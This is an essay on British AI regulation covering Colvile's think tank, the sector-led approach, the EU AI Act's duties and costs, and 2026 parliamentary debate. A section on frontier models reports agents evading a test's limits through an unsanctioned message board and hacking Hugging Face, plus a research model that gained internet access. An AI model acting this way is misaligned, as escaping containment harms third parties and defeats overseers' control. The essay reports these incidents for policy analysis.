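# Robert Colvile, the Centre for Policy Studies and light-touch AI regulation in Britain

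## Robert Colvile, British AI policy and the EU AI Act

Robert Colvile is a British journalist and policy writer who ran the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS), a free-market think tank in London, from 2017 until 2026. The AI policy closest to the think tank's general outlook is light-touch regulation, which imposes few AI-specific legal duties and relies on existing law, guidance and voluntary commitments. Britain has broadly taken this approach since 2023. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, instead sets legal duties for AI systems and models according to their risk, and it also applies to British companies that sell in the EU.

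### Colvile and the Centre for Policy Studies

Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded the CPS in 1974 to challenge the post-war consensus on economic policy and argue for free markets. It works mainly on tax, business, housing, energy and innovation. It takes credit for policies including free ports and "full expensing", which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment from its taxable profit at once. In *The Responsible Society*, an essay for the 2025 centenary of Thatcher's birth, Colvile argued that Britain's core problem is still the one Thatcher diagnosed, that "the state has grown large and the people have grown too small". Who Funds You?, a website that grades British think tanks on how much they disclose about their donors, gave the CPS a D in 2023, on a scale from A to E.

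Before joining the CPS, Colvile spent a decade at the Telegraph, where he became head of comment, and was news director at BuzzFeed UK. In 2016 Bloomsbury published his book *The Great Acceleration*, on how and why life is getting faster. He took leave from the think tank in 2019 to help write the Conservative Party's election manifesto, which adopted a number of CPS policies. According to *Robert Colvile*, a biography on the website of the Civitas Institute, a University of Texas research centre, he also advises the JCB Group and sat on a government advisory group on trade from 2020 to 2023. Colvile says his weekly political column in The Sunday Times began in June 2020.

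Colvile no longer directs the CPS. The Spectator's *Liam Halligan to run Thatcher's think tank* (2026) reported on 15 July that he was stepping down but would remain involved, and that Liam Halligan, an economist and Sunday Telegraph columnist, would succeed him. By October, Halligan's contributor page at the business newspaper City AM, *Liam Halligan*, listed him as director. Colvile's other two posts are less certain. In March 2026 the Civitas Institute still listed him as a Sunday Times columnist and as editor-in-chief of CapX, the centre-right comment site that the CPS launched in 2014. The Spectator's report mentioned neither job, so it is unclear whether he gave up the CapX title when he left the directorship.

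Colvile's best-documented recent statement on regulation came in December 2025, while he was still director, in evidence for the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Regulators and growth* (2025). He discussed regulation in general, with examples from housing, water, mortgages and data protection. No piece on AI legislation under his own name has been found.

### The sector-led approach

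In March 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented Parliament with a white paper, a document that sets out government policy before any bill. The paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, committed Britain to a sector-led approach, in which existing regulators would each oversee AI in their own field, with no single AI law or AI regulator.

The argument for this starts from how people use AI. A chatbot that summarises a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, so ministers chose to regulate the use and not the underlying technology. Existing regulators already know the uses. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights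 Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law. Each would keep its powers and work out what five common principles mean in its own field:

- Safety, security and robustness: the system works reliably, resists attack, and has someone checking it for risks throughout its life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people can find out when an organisation is using AI and, in as much detail as the risk warrants, how the system reaches its results.
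- Fairness: the system does not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- Accountability and governance: identifiable people answer for what the system does.
- Contestability and redress: someone on the wrong end of a harmful decision can challenge it.

The government decided not to put these principles in statute at first, saying that new legal requirements could hold back innovation and would make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed. The principles therefore do not bind companies directly, but regulators may now interpret the laws they already enforce with the principles in mind.

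After an initial period, and when Parliament had time, ministers expected to place a duty on regulators, but not on companies, to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to take the principles into account when making decisions, but could still use their own judgement about what the principles required. The UK government said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary version was working.

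The white paper also responded to firms that complained of a patchwork of AI law rather than too little of it. AI products fell under several regulators, and firms said that without cross-cutting rules they were unsure what they had to do. The paper proposed support functions inside central government, without creating a new AI regulator. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, assess risks across the economy, look ahead for new ones, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. They would also support a "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators directly help innovators get new products to market. The Conservative government behind the paper lost office in July 2024, and Labour ministers have set policy since.

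### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a single law that applies directly in all 27 member states. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Much of it is modelled on EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts, which require a manufacturer to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The duties depend mostly on what an AI system is for.

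Article 5 bans the sale and use of AI that manipulates people into significant harm, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm. It also bans social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment), predicting from a profile alone that an individual will commit a crime, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow circumstances.

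Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk AI systems, which must meet set requirements before sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (such as hiring), access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in the Annex III areas are exempt if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile individuals.

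Transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. A chatbot's maker has to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Makers of generative systems have to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose it. The Act imposes almost no duties for systems outside all these categories, such as ordinary spam filters.

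A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the basis for other products. Their makers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications), a proxy for capability. A company whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Makers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious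 incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

The maximum fines are:

| Breach | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
| --- | --- |
| Banned uses | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |
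| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

For small and medium-sized companies, the ceilings that national authorities apply are the lower of the two amounts.

The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and users of a system whose output is used in the EU. A company that runs its software on a server in London is therefore still covered if a manager in Lyon acts on the results.

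### One hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a London company sells software that reads job applications, scores each candidate and ranks them. Its first customer is a private employer in Manchester, which interviews only the top twenty.

The London company needs no approval, registration or safety mark to make this sale, because no British law regulates hiring software as AI. The duties that do apply come from general law, and most fall on the employer.

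Under the Equality Act 2010, the employer must not discriminate in how it chooses staff. This includes indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. For example, software that marks applicants down for career breaks could indirectly discriminate against women. The employer must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. The software company is liable mainly if it knowingly helps the employer to break the law. A rejected applicant can take the employer to an employment tribunal, and the EHRC can investigate.

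Data protection law adds further duties. The employer is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use applicants' data, and the software company is its "processor", which follows the employer's instructions under a contract. The employer needs a lawful basis for using the data and must tell applicants what it does with their data. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to applicants, the employer must also assess the risks beforehand. Applicants whom the software rejects without meaningful human involvement have a right to be told of the decision, make their case, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. The ICO, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 converts into an Information Commission, enforces these rules and can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The white paper's five principles affect employers only through the two regulators,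 for instance through their advice on what to check for fairness.

The second customer is a private employer in Lyon. Discrimination and data protection law apply here too, with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in roughly the ICO's place. But the tool is now also a high-risk system, since Annex III names software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and the exemption for narrow tasks is not available because scoring applicants involves profiling them. In the Act's terms the London company is the "provider". Before the sale it has to:

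- run a documented process for finding and reducing risks, and keep it going for as long as the product is in use;
- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give the employer instructions that cover the tool's accuracy and limitations;
- design the tool so that a person can oversee it and override its results;
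- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- set up a quality management system;
- assess the tool against all these requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and enter the tool in an EU database;
- appoint a representative inside the EU, because the company itself is outside it.

The company does the conformity assessment itself, since the Act does not require an outside inspector for hiring software. After the sale it has to monitor how the tool performs, correct faults and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the company might have to report a discriminatory ranking.

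The French employer, as "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure the data it feeds in are relevant, watch for problems and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell applicants that the tool plays a part in decisions about them. Applicants significantly affected by a resulting decision can demand a clear explanation of the tool's role.

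France's market surveillance authority for this kind of system is the main enforcer. It can demand documents, order corrections and have the product withdrawn from sale. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request the documentation. If the London company built its tool on another firm's general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises that firm's duties for the model, while the London company remains responsible for the hiring tool. The text adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties for hiring software, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it.

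## What Colvile and his think tank have argued

Colvile has published little on AI regulation that is easy to find, though he may have said more in his Sunday Times columns, many of which are behind a paywall. His longest work on technology, *The Great Acceleration*, came out six years before ChatGPT. In October 2023 the Centre for Policy Studies published Matthew Feeney's report on regulating AI. Colvile was director at the time, but that doesn't show that he agreed with Feeney's arguments.

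### Colvile on speed and government

In his own summary of *The Great Acceleration*, Colvile calls the speeding up of society "the most exciting process in the world". He expects it to improve everyone's lives but also to bring "extraordinary turbulence". Macmillan is more optimistic in its catalogue entry for the book, arguing that the positives outnumber the negatives and that if the acceleration is inevitable, we should rush to embrace it.

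According to Brian Clegg's 2016 review of *The Great Acceleration*, in most chapters Colvile takes one area of life, sets out the worrying effects of speed, and then argues that the benefits outweigh them. For example, he expects faster markets to favour a few giant companies and a mass of tiny ones, with the loss of many decent mid-range jobs in between. Clegg liked the book and found its optimism convincing on young people's use of social media, but much less so on finance and politics.

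Colvile's complaints about government mostly concern how it works day to day. According to Steven Poole's review in The Spectator, Colvile argues that round-the-clock news leads politicians to waste time on gossip and soundbites, and that the state loses a lot of money on failed IT contracts, which it could save by using agile in-house teams. Colvile also thinks online petitions might improve democracy. These are arguments for quicker government rather than less regulation, so someone could accept them all and still want Parliament to pass an AI law quickly.

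Colvile has touched on AI in his journalism. "Dancing with robots", which he wrote for The Spectator in September 2016, opens with a neural network that a Google team built in 2012 and trained on ten million images. In April 2020 he returned to the book's thesis in the same magazine, in a piece on whether the world is speeding up or slowing down that began, "Ah well. It was a nice try." These articles and his more general evidence to the House of Lords in 2025 are not enough to show whether he has changed his mind about AI, and his dislike of a large state does not establish his position on the EU AI Act.

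### Feeney's 2023 report

Feeney was head of technology and innovation at the Centre for Policy Studies. He had previously run the emerging technologies project at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, according to his LibertyCon speaker page. His report, *Regulating artificial intelligence: the risks and opportunities*, came out on 12 October 2023, about three weeks before the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

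The first premise of Feeney's report is that people exaggerate the dangers of AI. Since the launch of ChatGPT, commentators had warned that AI could upend economies, disrupt democratic institutions and even destroy civilisations. According to Smart Thinking's summary, Feeney challenges these widely cited concerns. The CPS announcement, listed under Josh Coupland's name, calls "sci-fi narratives" about AI's destructive potential "overblown".

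A second premise is that badly chosen rules can stifle innovation. Feeney looks for an approach that would support safe use and calm public concern while leaving companies room to develop new products, rather than rejecting rules altogether. The CPS likewise presented the summit as a chance for Britain to "take the lead on AI regulation" and show it was open to the companies building the next generation of AI. In 2023, then, the think tank publicly supported regulating AI in a way that would attract the industry to Britain.

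Feeney had discussed the same fears some months earlier on the podcast of CapX, the think tank's comment site. The episode, *AI-pocalypse now?*, followed the March 2023 open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The interviewers asked him about superintelligent AI making humanity obsolete, and about what they called the "more prosaic and immediate" worries of mass unemployment and disinformation.

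By 2026 CapX was giving more attention to what Britain could gain from AI. That year it recorded a session at the Margaret Thatcher Conference in London on how Britain could turn its strengths in AI into lasting prosperity. The speakers came from the software company Palantir and the chip start-up Fractile, so their views are not the think tank's, but CapX said in its own introduction that Britain may have stumbled into one of the best positions in the world to win the "AI race".

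### When it makes sense to wait for evidence

Waiting for real harms to appear before regulating them seems sensible if the fears are exaggerated, but it conflicts with the precautionary principle. Under that principle, lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures when the possible harm is serious. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The EU AI Act is precautionary in this sense because a company must meet the requirements for high-risk systems before selling one, even if nobody has shown that that particular product does harm.

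The Institute of Economic Affairs, another free-market think tank, made the most direct attack on precaution in the British debate of 2023. On 26 October Sunak warned in a speech that humanity could lose control of superintelligent AI, but said that the government would not rush to regulate. In the institute's *AI overregulation risks human progress*, Matthew Lesh welcomed the decision not to rush. He argued that "precautionary overregulation" would hold back progress, put off foreign investors and leave Britain an AI backwater. He also listed AI's potential benefits, including self-driving cars, better medical diagnosis and personalised teaching.

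Lesh has a point that delay can also do harm. If a rule delays a tool that finds tumours earlier, some patients will die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody will be able to identify them. A version of the precautionary principle based only on the harm done by technology would leave out these deaths.

A simple calculation shows when it is better to wait. Suppose a rule costs £100 million whenever the government introduces it, and there is a 10% chance that the technology turns out to be harmful. Acting now costs £100 million for certain, while waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the country still pays for the rule and also suffers any irreversible damage done before the rule takes effect.

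If that permanent damage is £50 million, waiting has an expected cost of £15 million (10% of £150 million) and is clearly better. The two options break even at £900 million of permanent damage, and above that acting early is cheaper. This assumes the early rule works perfectly. If ministers misjudge the technology and their rule prevents only half the damage, the break-even point doubles to £1.8 billion.

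The figures are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether a harm is visible and reversible. When people notice a problem quickly and can fix it, it does little permanent damage, and waiting is usually the better choice. Hidden or irreversible harms cause more permanent damage.

The fears Feeney discussed differ a lot in this respect. Mass job losses would show up in employment figures fairly soon, and a government could respond with benefits, retraining or tax changes, although long unemployment can do people lasting damage. Waiting is a reasonable policy for job losses, provided the government is ready to act. Disinformation is harder to deal with afterwards. Researchers may need months to work out whether a campaign of fake material changed any votes, and countries very rarely rerun a national election.

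Some ordinary harms are also hard to see. If the hiring tool from the previous section marks down a woman in Manchester for a career break, she may learn only that she didn't get an interview. The pattern may not emerge until someone compares thousands of applicants' results, and by then other people have the jobs. A tribunal can award her compensation, but first she has to suspect that something went wrong. Scepticism about science-fiction scenarios doesn't help here, because the harm can occur without AI becoming very powerful.

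Waiting for evidence is weakest as a policy for catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because it depends on having good early warning indicators. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee published its conclusions on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) reported that the committee partly agreed with Feeney, in that it thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems. But the committee would not rule out catastrophe. It said that dangerous capabilities could spread quickly and uncontrollably, and that there were no good early warning indicators.

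Speed makes this worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI drove very rapid technological progress. Institutions would have to make major decisions much faster than they were designed to, with no time for "slow trial and error". How much weight this deserves depends on how likely such an explosion is, but if it is at all likely, a government that plans to learn from its mistakes may not have time to do so.

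Feeney would presumably reply with the first premise of the 2023 report, that the dangers are overblown. In the calculation above, that means a lower probability of harm. Cutting it from 10% to 1% raises the break-even point from £900 million to £9.9 billion, which is enough to defeat the case for many precautionary rules. But the losses from a collapse of civilisation would be far greater than that, so to justify waiting, a sceptic has to show that the risk is extremely small, which is much harder than showing that popular accounts exaggerate it. AI systems have also become far more capable since October 2023, so fears that were overblown then may not be overblown now.

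The same arithmetic can also be abused to argue for regulation, because anyone can imagine a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any rule. People who want precautionary laws therefore need to give some reason to think that the danger is real and that their proposed rule would reduce it.

Precautions are easiest to defend when they are cheap and produce evidence. The Lords committee, for example, called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. These tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt, and if they keep finding nothing, they strengthen the case for leaving companies alone. Someone who wants evidence before regulating therefore has good reason to support them.

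## The case for binding AI law in Britain

No British law requires the safety tests that the Lords committee called for. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests frontier models before release, but only because developers let it. In autumn 2026 two cross-party parliamentary committees concluded that Britain needs binding rules. One was mainly worried about people harmed by AI already in use, and the other about frontier models.

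### Gaps between regulators

The first report was the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee accepts that plenty of existing law applies to AI, but calls the overall picture "patchy and confused". At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. No single body coordinates them, so some harms fall outside every regulator's remit and the victims get no redress.

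The committee also argues that AI makes it unusually hard to complain. People often don't know that a system played a part in a decision about them, and there may be nobody who can explain why it produced a particular result. Even if the rejected applicant in Manchester suspected the hiring tool, she would have to work out whether to go to an employment tribunal about discrimination or to the ICO about her data.

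The committee's other main complaint is that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to their customers. The Manchester employer, who carries most of the legal duties, didn't choose the training data and may have no way to inspect the model. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That is often the developer, who can fix a fault once for every customer, while hundreds of employers would each have to discover it separately. But a developer can't foresee everything customers will do with its product, so customers have to keep some of the responsibility.

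The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and create a new AI regulator backed by strong sanctions. This is close to the structure of the EU AI Act. The committee also discusses prior approval for high-risk activities, which could be stricter than the EU rules for hiring software, where the company does its own assessment.

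Some of the committee's examples support a general AI law better than others. One is sexualised deepfakes, but Parliament had already dealt with part of that problem through a narrow provision in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it a crime to create such images of adults without their consent. Another is the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Ministers could change that without a bill because they run the prison service in England and Wales. The committee's case is stronger on software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, because the employers are private, the workers may never learn why the software flagged them, and no regulator routinely supervises how employers use such tools.

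New powers would also achieve little without people to use them. The EHRC, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom warned in evidence in February 2026 that statutory powers alone would not solve the problem, Computer Weekly reported, and the hearing pointed to a need for more money and closer cooperation. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) had already raised overlapping remits, coordination and resources. A new regulator would have to compete for the same scarce experts, though it might make better use of them than 13 bodies each trying to hire their own.

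The government had two months to respond to the human rights report. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, notes in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### Frontier models before anyone uses them

The sector-led approach assumes that the risks of AI arise when people put it to use. An incident in July 2026 made this harder to believe. Several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and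 ARIA governance*, 2026).

Anthropic and AISI reported incidents of their own. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that all of them arose in testing or development. There was no medical device for the medicines regulator to examine and no financial product for the Financial Conduct Authority, so regulating the use of AI could not have prevented them.

The Commons business committee took up this problem in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It found ten gaps in Britain's framework:

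1. No definition of which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No statutory power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of what companies claim about safety.
4. Too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release.
5. No requirement to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. No mandatory reporting of incidents.
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment.
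8. Too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which anyone can then copy.
9. Inadequate liability and redress.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

Most of these gaps concern what happens before a hospital, bank or employer gets hold of a model. AISI can't currently fill them because it isn't a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

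The committee suggests combining five approaches to close the gaps: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. It argues that each has limitations on its own. The duty to prevent harm would be the biggest change for developers, but it would depend heavily on closing the first gap, because a company can't know whether it has done enough until somebody decides what level of risk is acceptable.

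Mandatory incident reporting looks like the easiest gap to close, because the government is already legislating for something similar in cybersecurity. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centres and certain digital service providers to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report some breaches that had not yet disrupted any service. If an AI company's agent broke into a data centre, it would be odd to require a report from the data centre but not from the AI company.

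The committee has more difficulty with jurisdiction. It acknowledges that American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. Britain could set conditions for selling a model to British customers, as the EU does for its own market, but it couldn't order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop a training run.

### British policy from 2024 to 2026

British governments have accepted part of this argument for years. In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the 2023 white paper, the Conservative government conceded that general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. It kept the sector-led approach but argued for placing targeted binding duties on the few developers of the most powerful models after it understood the risks better.

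Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim, but no bill appeared. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one speaker complained that the policy had stalled and that companies were preparing for potentially heavy-handed rules without knowing what they would be (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Businesses may therefore face much of the uncertainty of a new law without any of the protection it would give them.

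Narayan's public position shifted during 2026. In April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities by saying that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use. In the September statement on the summer's incidents, Narayan told MPs that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. Nine days later, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson who said ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. By 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, had told Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to assess and manage the risks, and was considering how to strengthen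 the cyber bill.

A week later the government tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company used its model.

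Smith also objects that the government introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, with very little time for scrutiny. This is fair, especially as Parliament usually cannot amend secondary legislation. But the objection supports a proper AI bill, which both Houses could debate line by line, at least as much as it supports having no new powers. Even on Smith's reading, the clause is part of a cybersecurity law and would do little for the applicant in Manchester.

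The powers were not yet in force in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the bill would return to the Lords on 7 December.

Meanwhile the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had become much more worried. On 30 November he read MPs part of a letter from AISI, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He then proposed four principles, which *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) published in full: human control at every level, transparency from developers (including rapid reporting of incidents), independent verification, and AI for good. The second and third correspond closely to gaps in *Guardrails for growth*. But Burnham offered the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's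 G20 presidency in 2027, not as a plan for a British law.

A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came close to ruling out a binding AI law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds had warned a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. California passed such a law in 2025, so a single jurisdiction can do it, but many of the leading developers are based there and can't easily avoid the law. They could much more easily leave Britain out of a release.

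### What OpenAI's pause shows

Britain would have less need for a binding AI law if companies reliably stopped when something went wrong. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company then made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

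This is good evidence for the light-touch side that a company will sometimes make a real sacrifice for safety without a legal order. Eleven days is a long time to stop frontier training in such a competitive industry. OpenAI's engineers also knew their own systems and could probably act faster than a regulator that first had to work out what had happened.

But the pause came about two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Narayan may be right that best practice would have prevented the summer's incidents, but it only helps if companies follow it. The September incident suggests OpenAI still had improvements to make. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop, when it was safe to restart and how much to tell the public. No British authority had the power to check those decisions, and no competitor had to pause or adopt the same controls.

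One case can't show how often companies notice a problem and carry on, because the public is much less likely to hear about it when they do. I am therefore wary of treating the pause as proof that self-regulation works. A modest law could keep most of what went well here by leaving the engineering to the company, while requiring it to report the incident and let independent experts check the repairs.

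AISI's own incident, though, is a warning to supporters of regulation that putting the government in charge doesn't guarantee competence. A public body full of specialists also ran a test that went further than intended, partly because it had deliberately allowed internet access. It stopped the work, investigated and published the results, much as a responsible company would.

### Narrow powers and ageing thresholds

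Defenders of the sector-led approach can accept much of this evidence and still oppose a general AI law. The medicines regulator knows far more about diagnostic software than a new AI regulator would, as financial supervisors do about credit scoring. Parliament can fill specific gaps with specific powers, as it did for sexual deepfakes and as ministers are trying to do through the cyber bill. I find this convincing for most products built on AI, but much less so for frontier models, because expertise in medicine or finance doesn't equip a regulator to judge whether a laboratory can contain its own agents.

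A law for frontier models has to define them, however, and the usual measure is the amount of computing used in training. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that relied only on California's threshold would not have covered those models.

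The problem gets worse with time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below even the EU's threshold. A fixed threshold can also become too strict, because more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, with models that are far behind the frontier.

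This is a strong objection to writing a single, fixed computing threshold into an Act of Parliament, but a weaker one to binding law in general. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it remains a useful first filter. In 2024 the Conservative government proposed thresholds that could change quickly and would combine computing with tests of what a model can do. The European Commission can already designate a model that falls below its threshold.

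Flexible thresholds do require Parliament to give somebody discretion to change them, which is what Smith dislikes about the October clause. Parliament could limit that discretion by requiring ministers to publish AISI's evidence for each change and win a vote in both Houses. Companies would have less certainty than under a fixed number, but they would know who decides and on what grounds.

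## Whether lighter rules give Britain an economic advantage

Supporters of light-touch regulation think Britain can attract AI companies by asking less of them than the EU does. For that to work, EU rules must raise costs or delay products, British companies must avoid those costs or delays, and investment or adoption must rise as a result. There is decent evidence that EU law delays some AI products, but most of it concerns data protection and competition law, not the AI Act. There is very little evidence that avoiding the Act has increased investment or adoption in Britain.

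### What the AI Act is likely to cost

The best-known estimate of the Act's cost is a bad one. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the proposed law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. It had apparently multiplied all expected AI investment by 17%, a figure from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS helped write for the European Commission. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that 17% was an upper bound, for companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. On those assumptions, the Act adds at most 1.7% to total AI spending.

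The cost can still be serious for a small company. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A large bank that already has one would be little affected, but a start-up could employ several engineers for that money.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier EU-wide estimate that makers of high-risk systems would pay at most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The upper total of €600 million is less than 0.1% of the €791 billion that the information and communications technology sector added to the EU economy in 2022.

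These figures assume that companies can use harmonised standards, which are technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies. Without them, each company has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data means. The Commission surveyed companies that had joined its voluntary AI Pact and concluded that missing standards would raise costs by an average of 34%, or €68–204 million a year.

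That 34% is probably too low. The survey answers average 34% only if the 40% of respondents who gave no estimate are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57%, and the extra cost to roughly €113–340 million. All of these numbers are forecasts, because the high-risk duties haven't started.

### The Draghi report and the postponement

The most influential criticism of EU technology law came in a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In a passage that Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He also objected that many of these laws are precautionary and dictate business practices in advance.

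According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi considered the aims of the AI Act praiseworthy but feared that complexity, overlaps and inconsistencies would hold back European AI. His complaint is mostly that too many rules interact badly, which can also happen in a country without an AI law. British companies made a similar complaint about overlapping regulators before the 2023 white paper.

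In a speech a year later, Draghi called the Act a source of uncertainty but acknowledged that its first rules, including the bans, had taken effect without major complications (transcript in Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). He was more worried about the high-risk duties, and Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported that he called for a pause while the EU assessed the drawbacks.

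In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay those duties until standards or similar guidance were ready, up to a final deadline. Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) became law on 8 July 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*, six days before the duties for hiring software would have started. The timetable is now:

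| Duties | Original start | New start |
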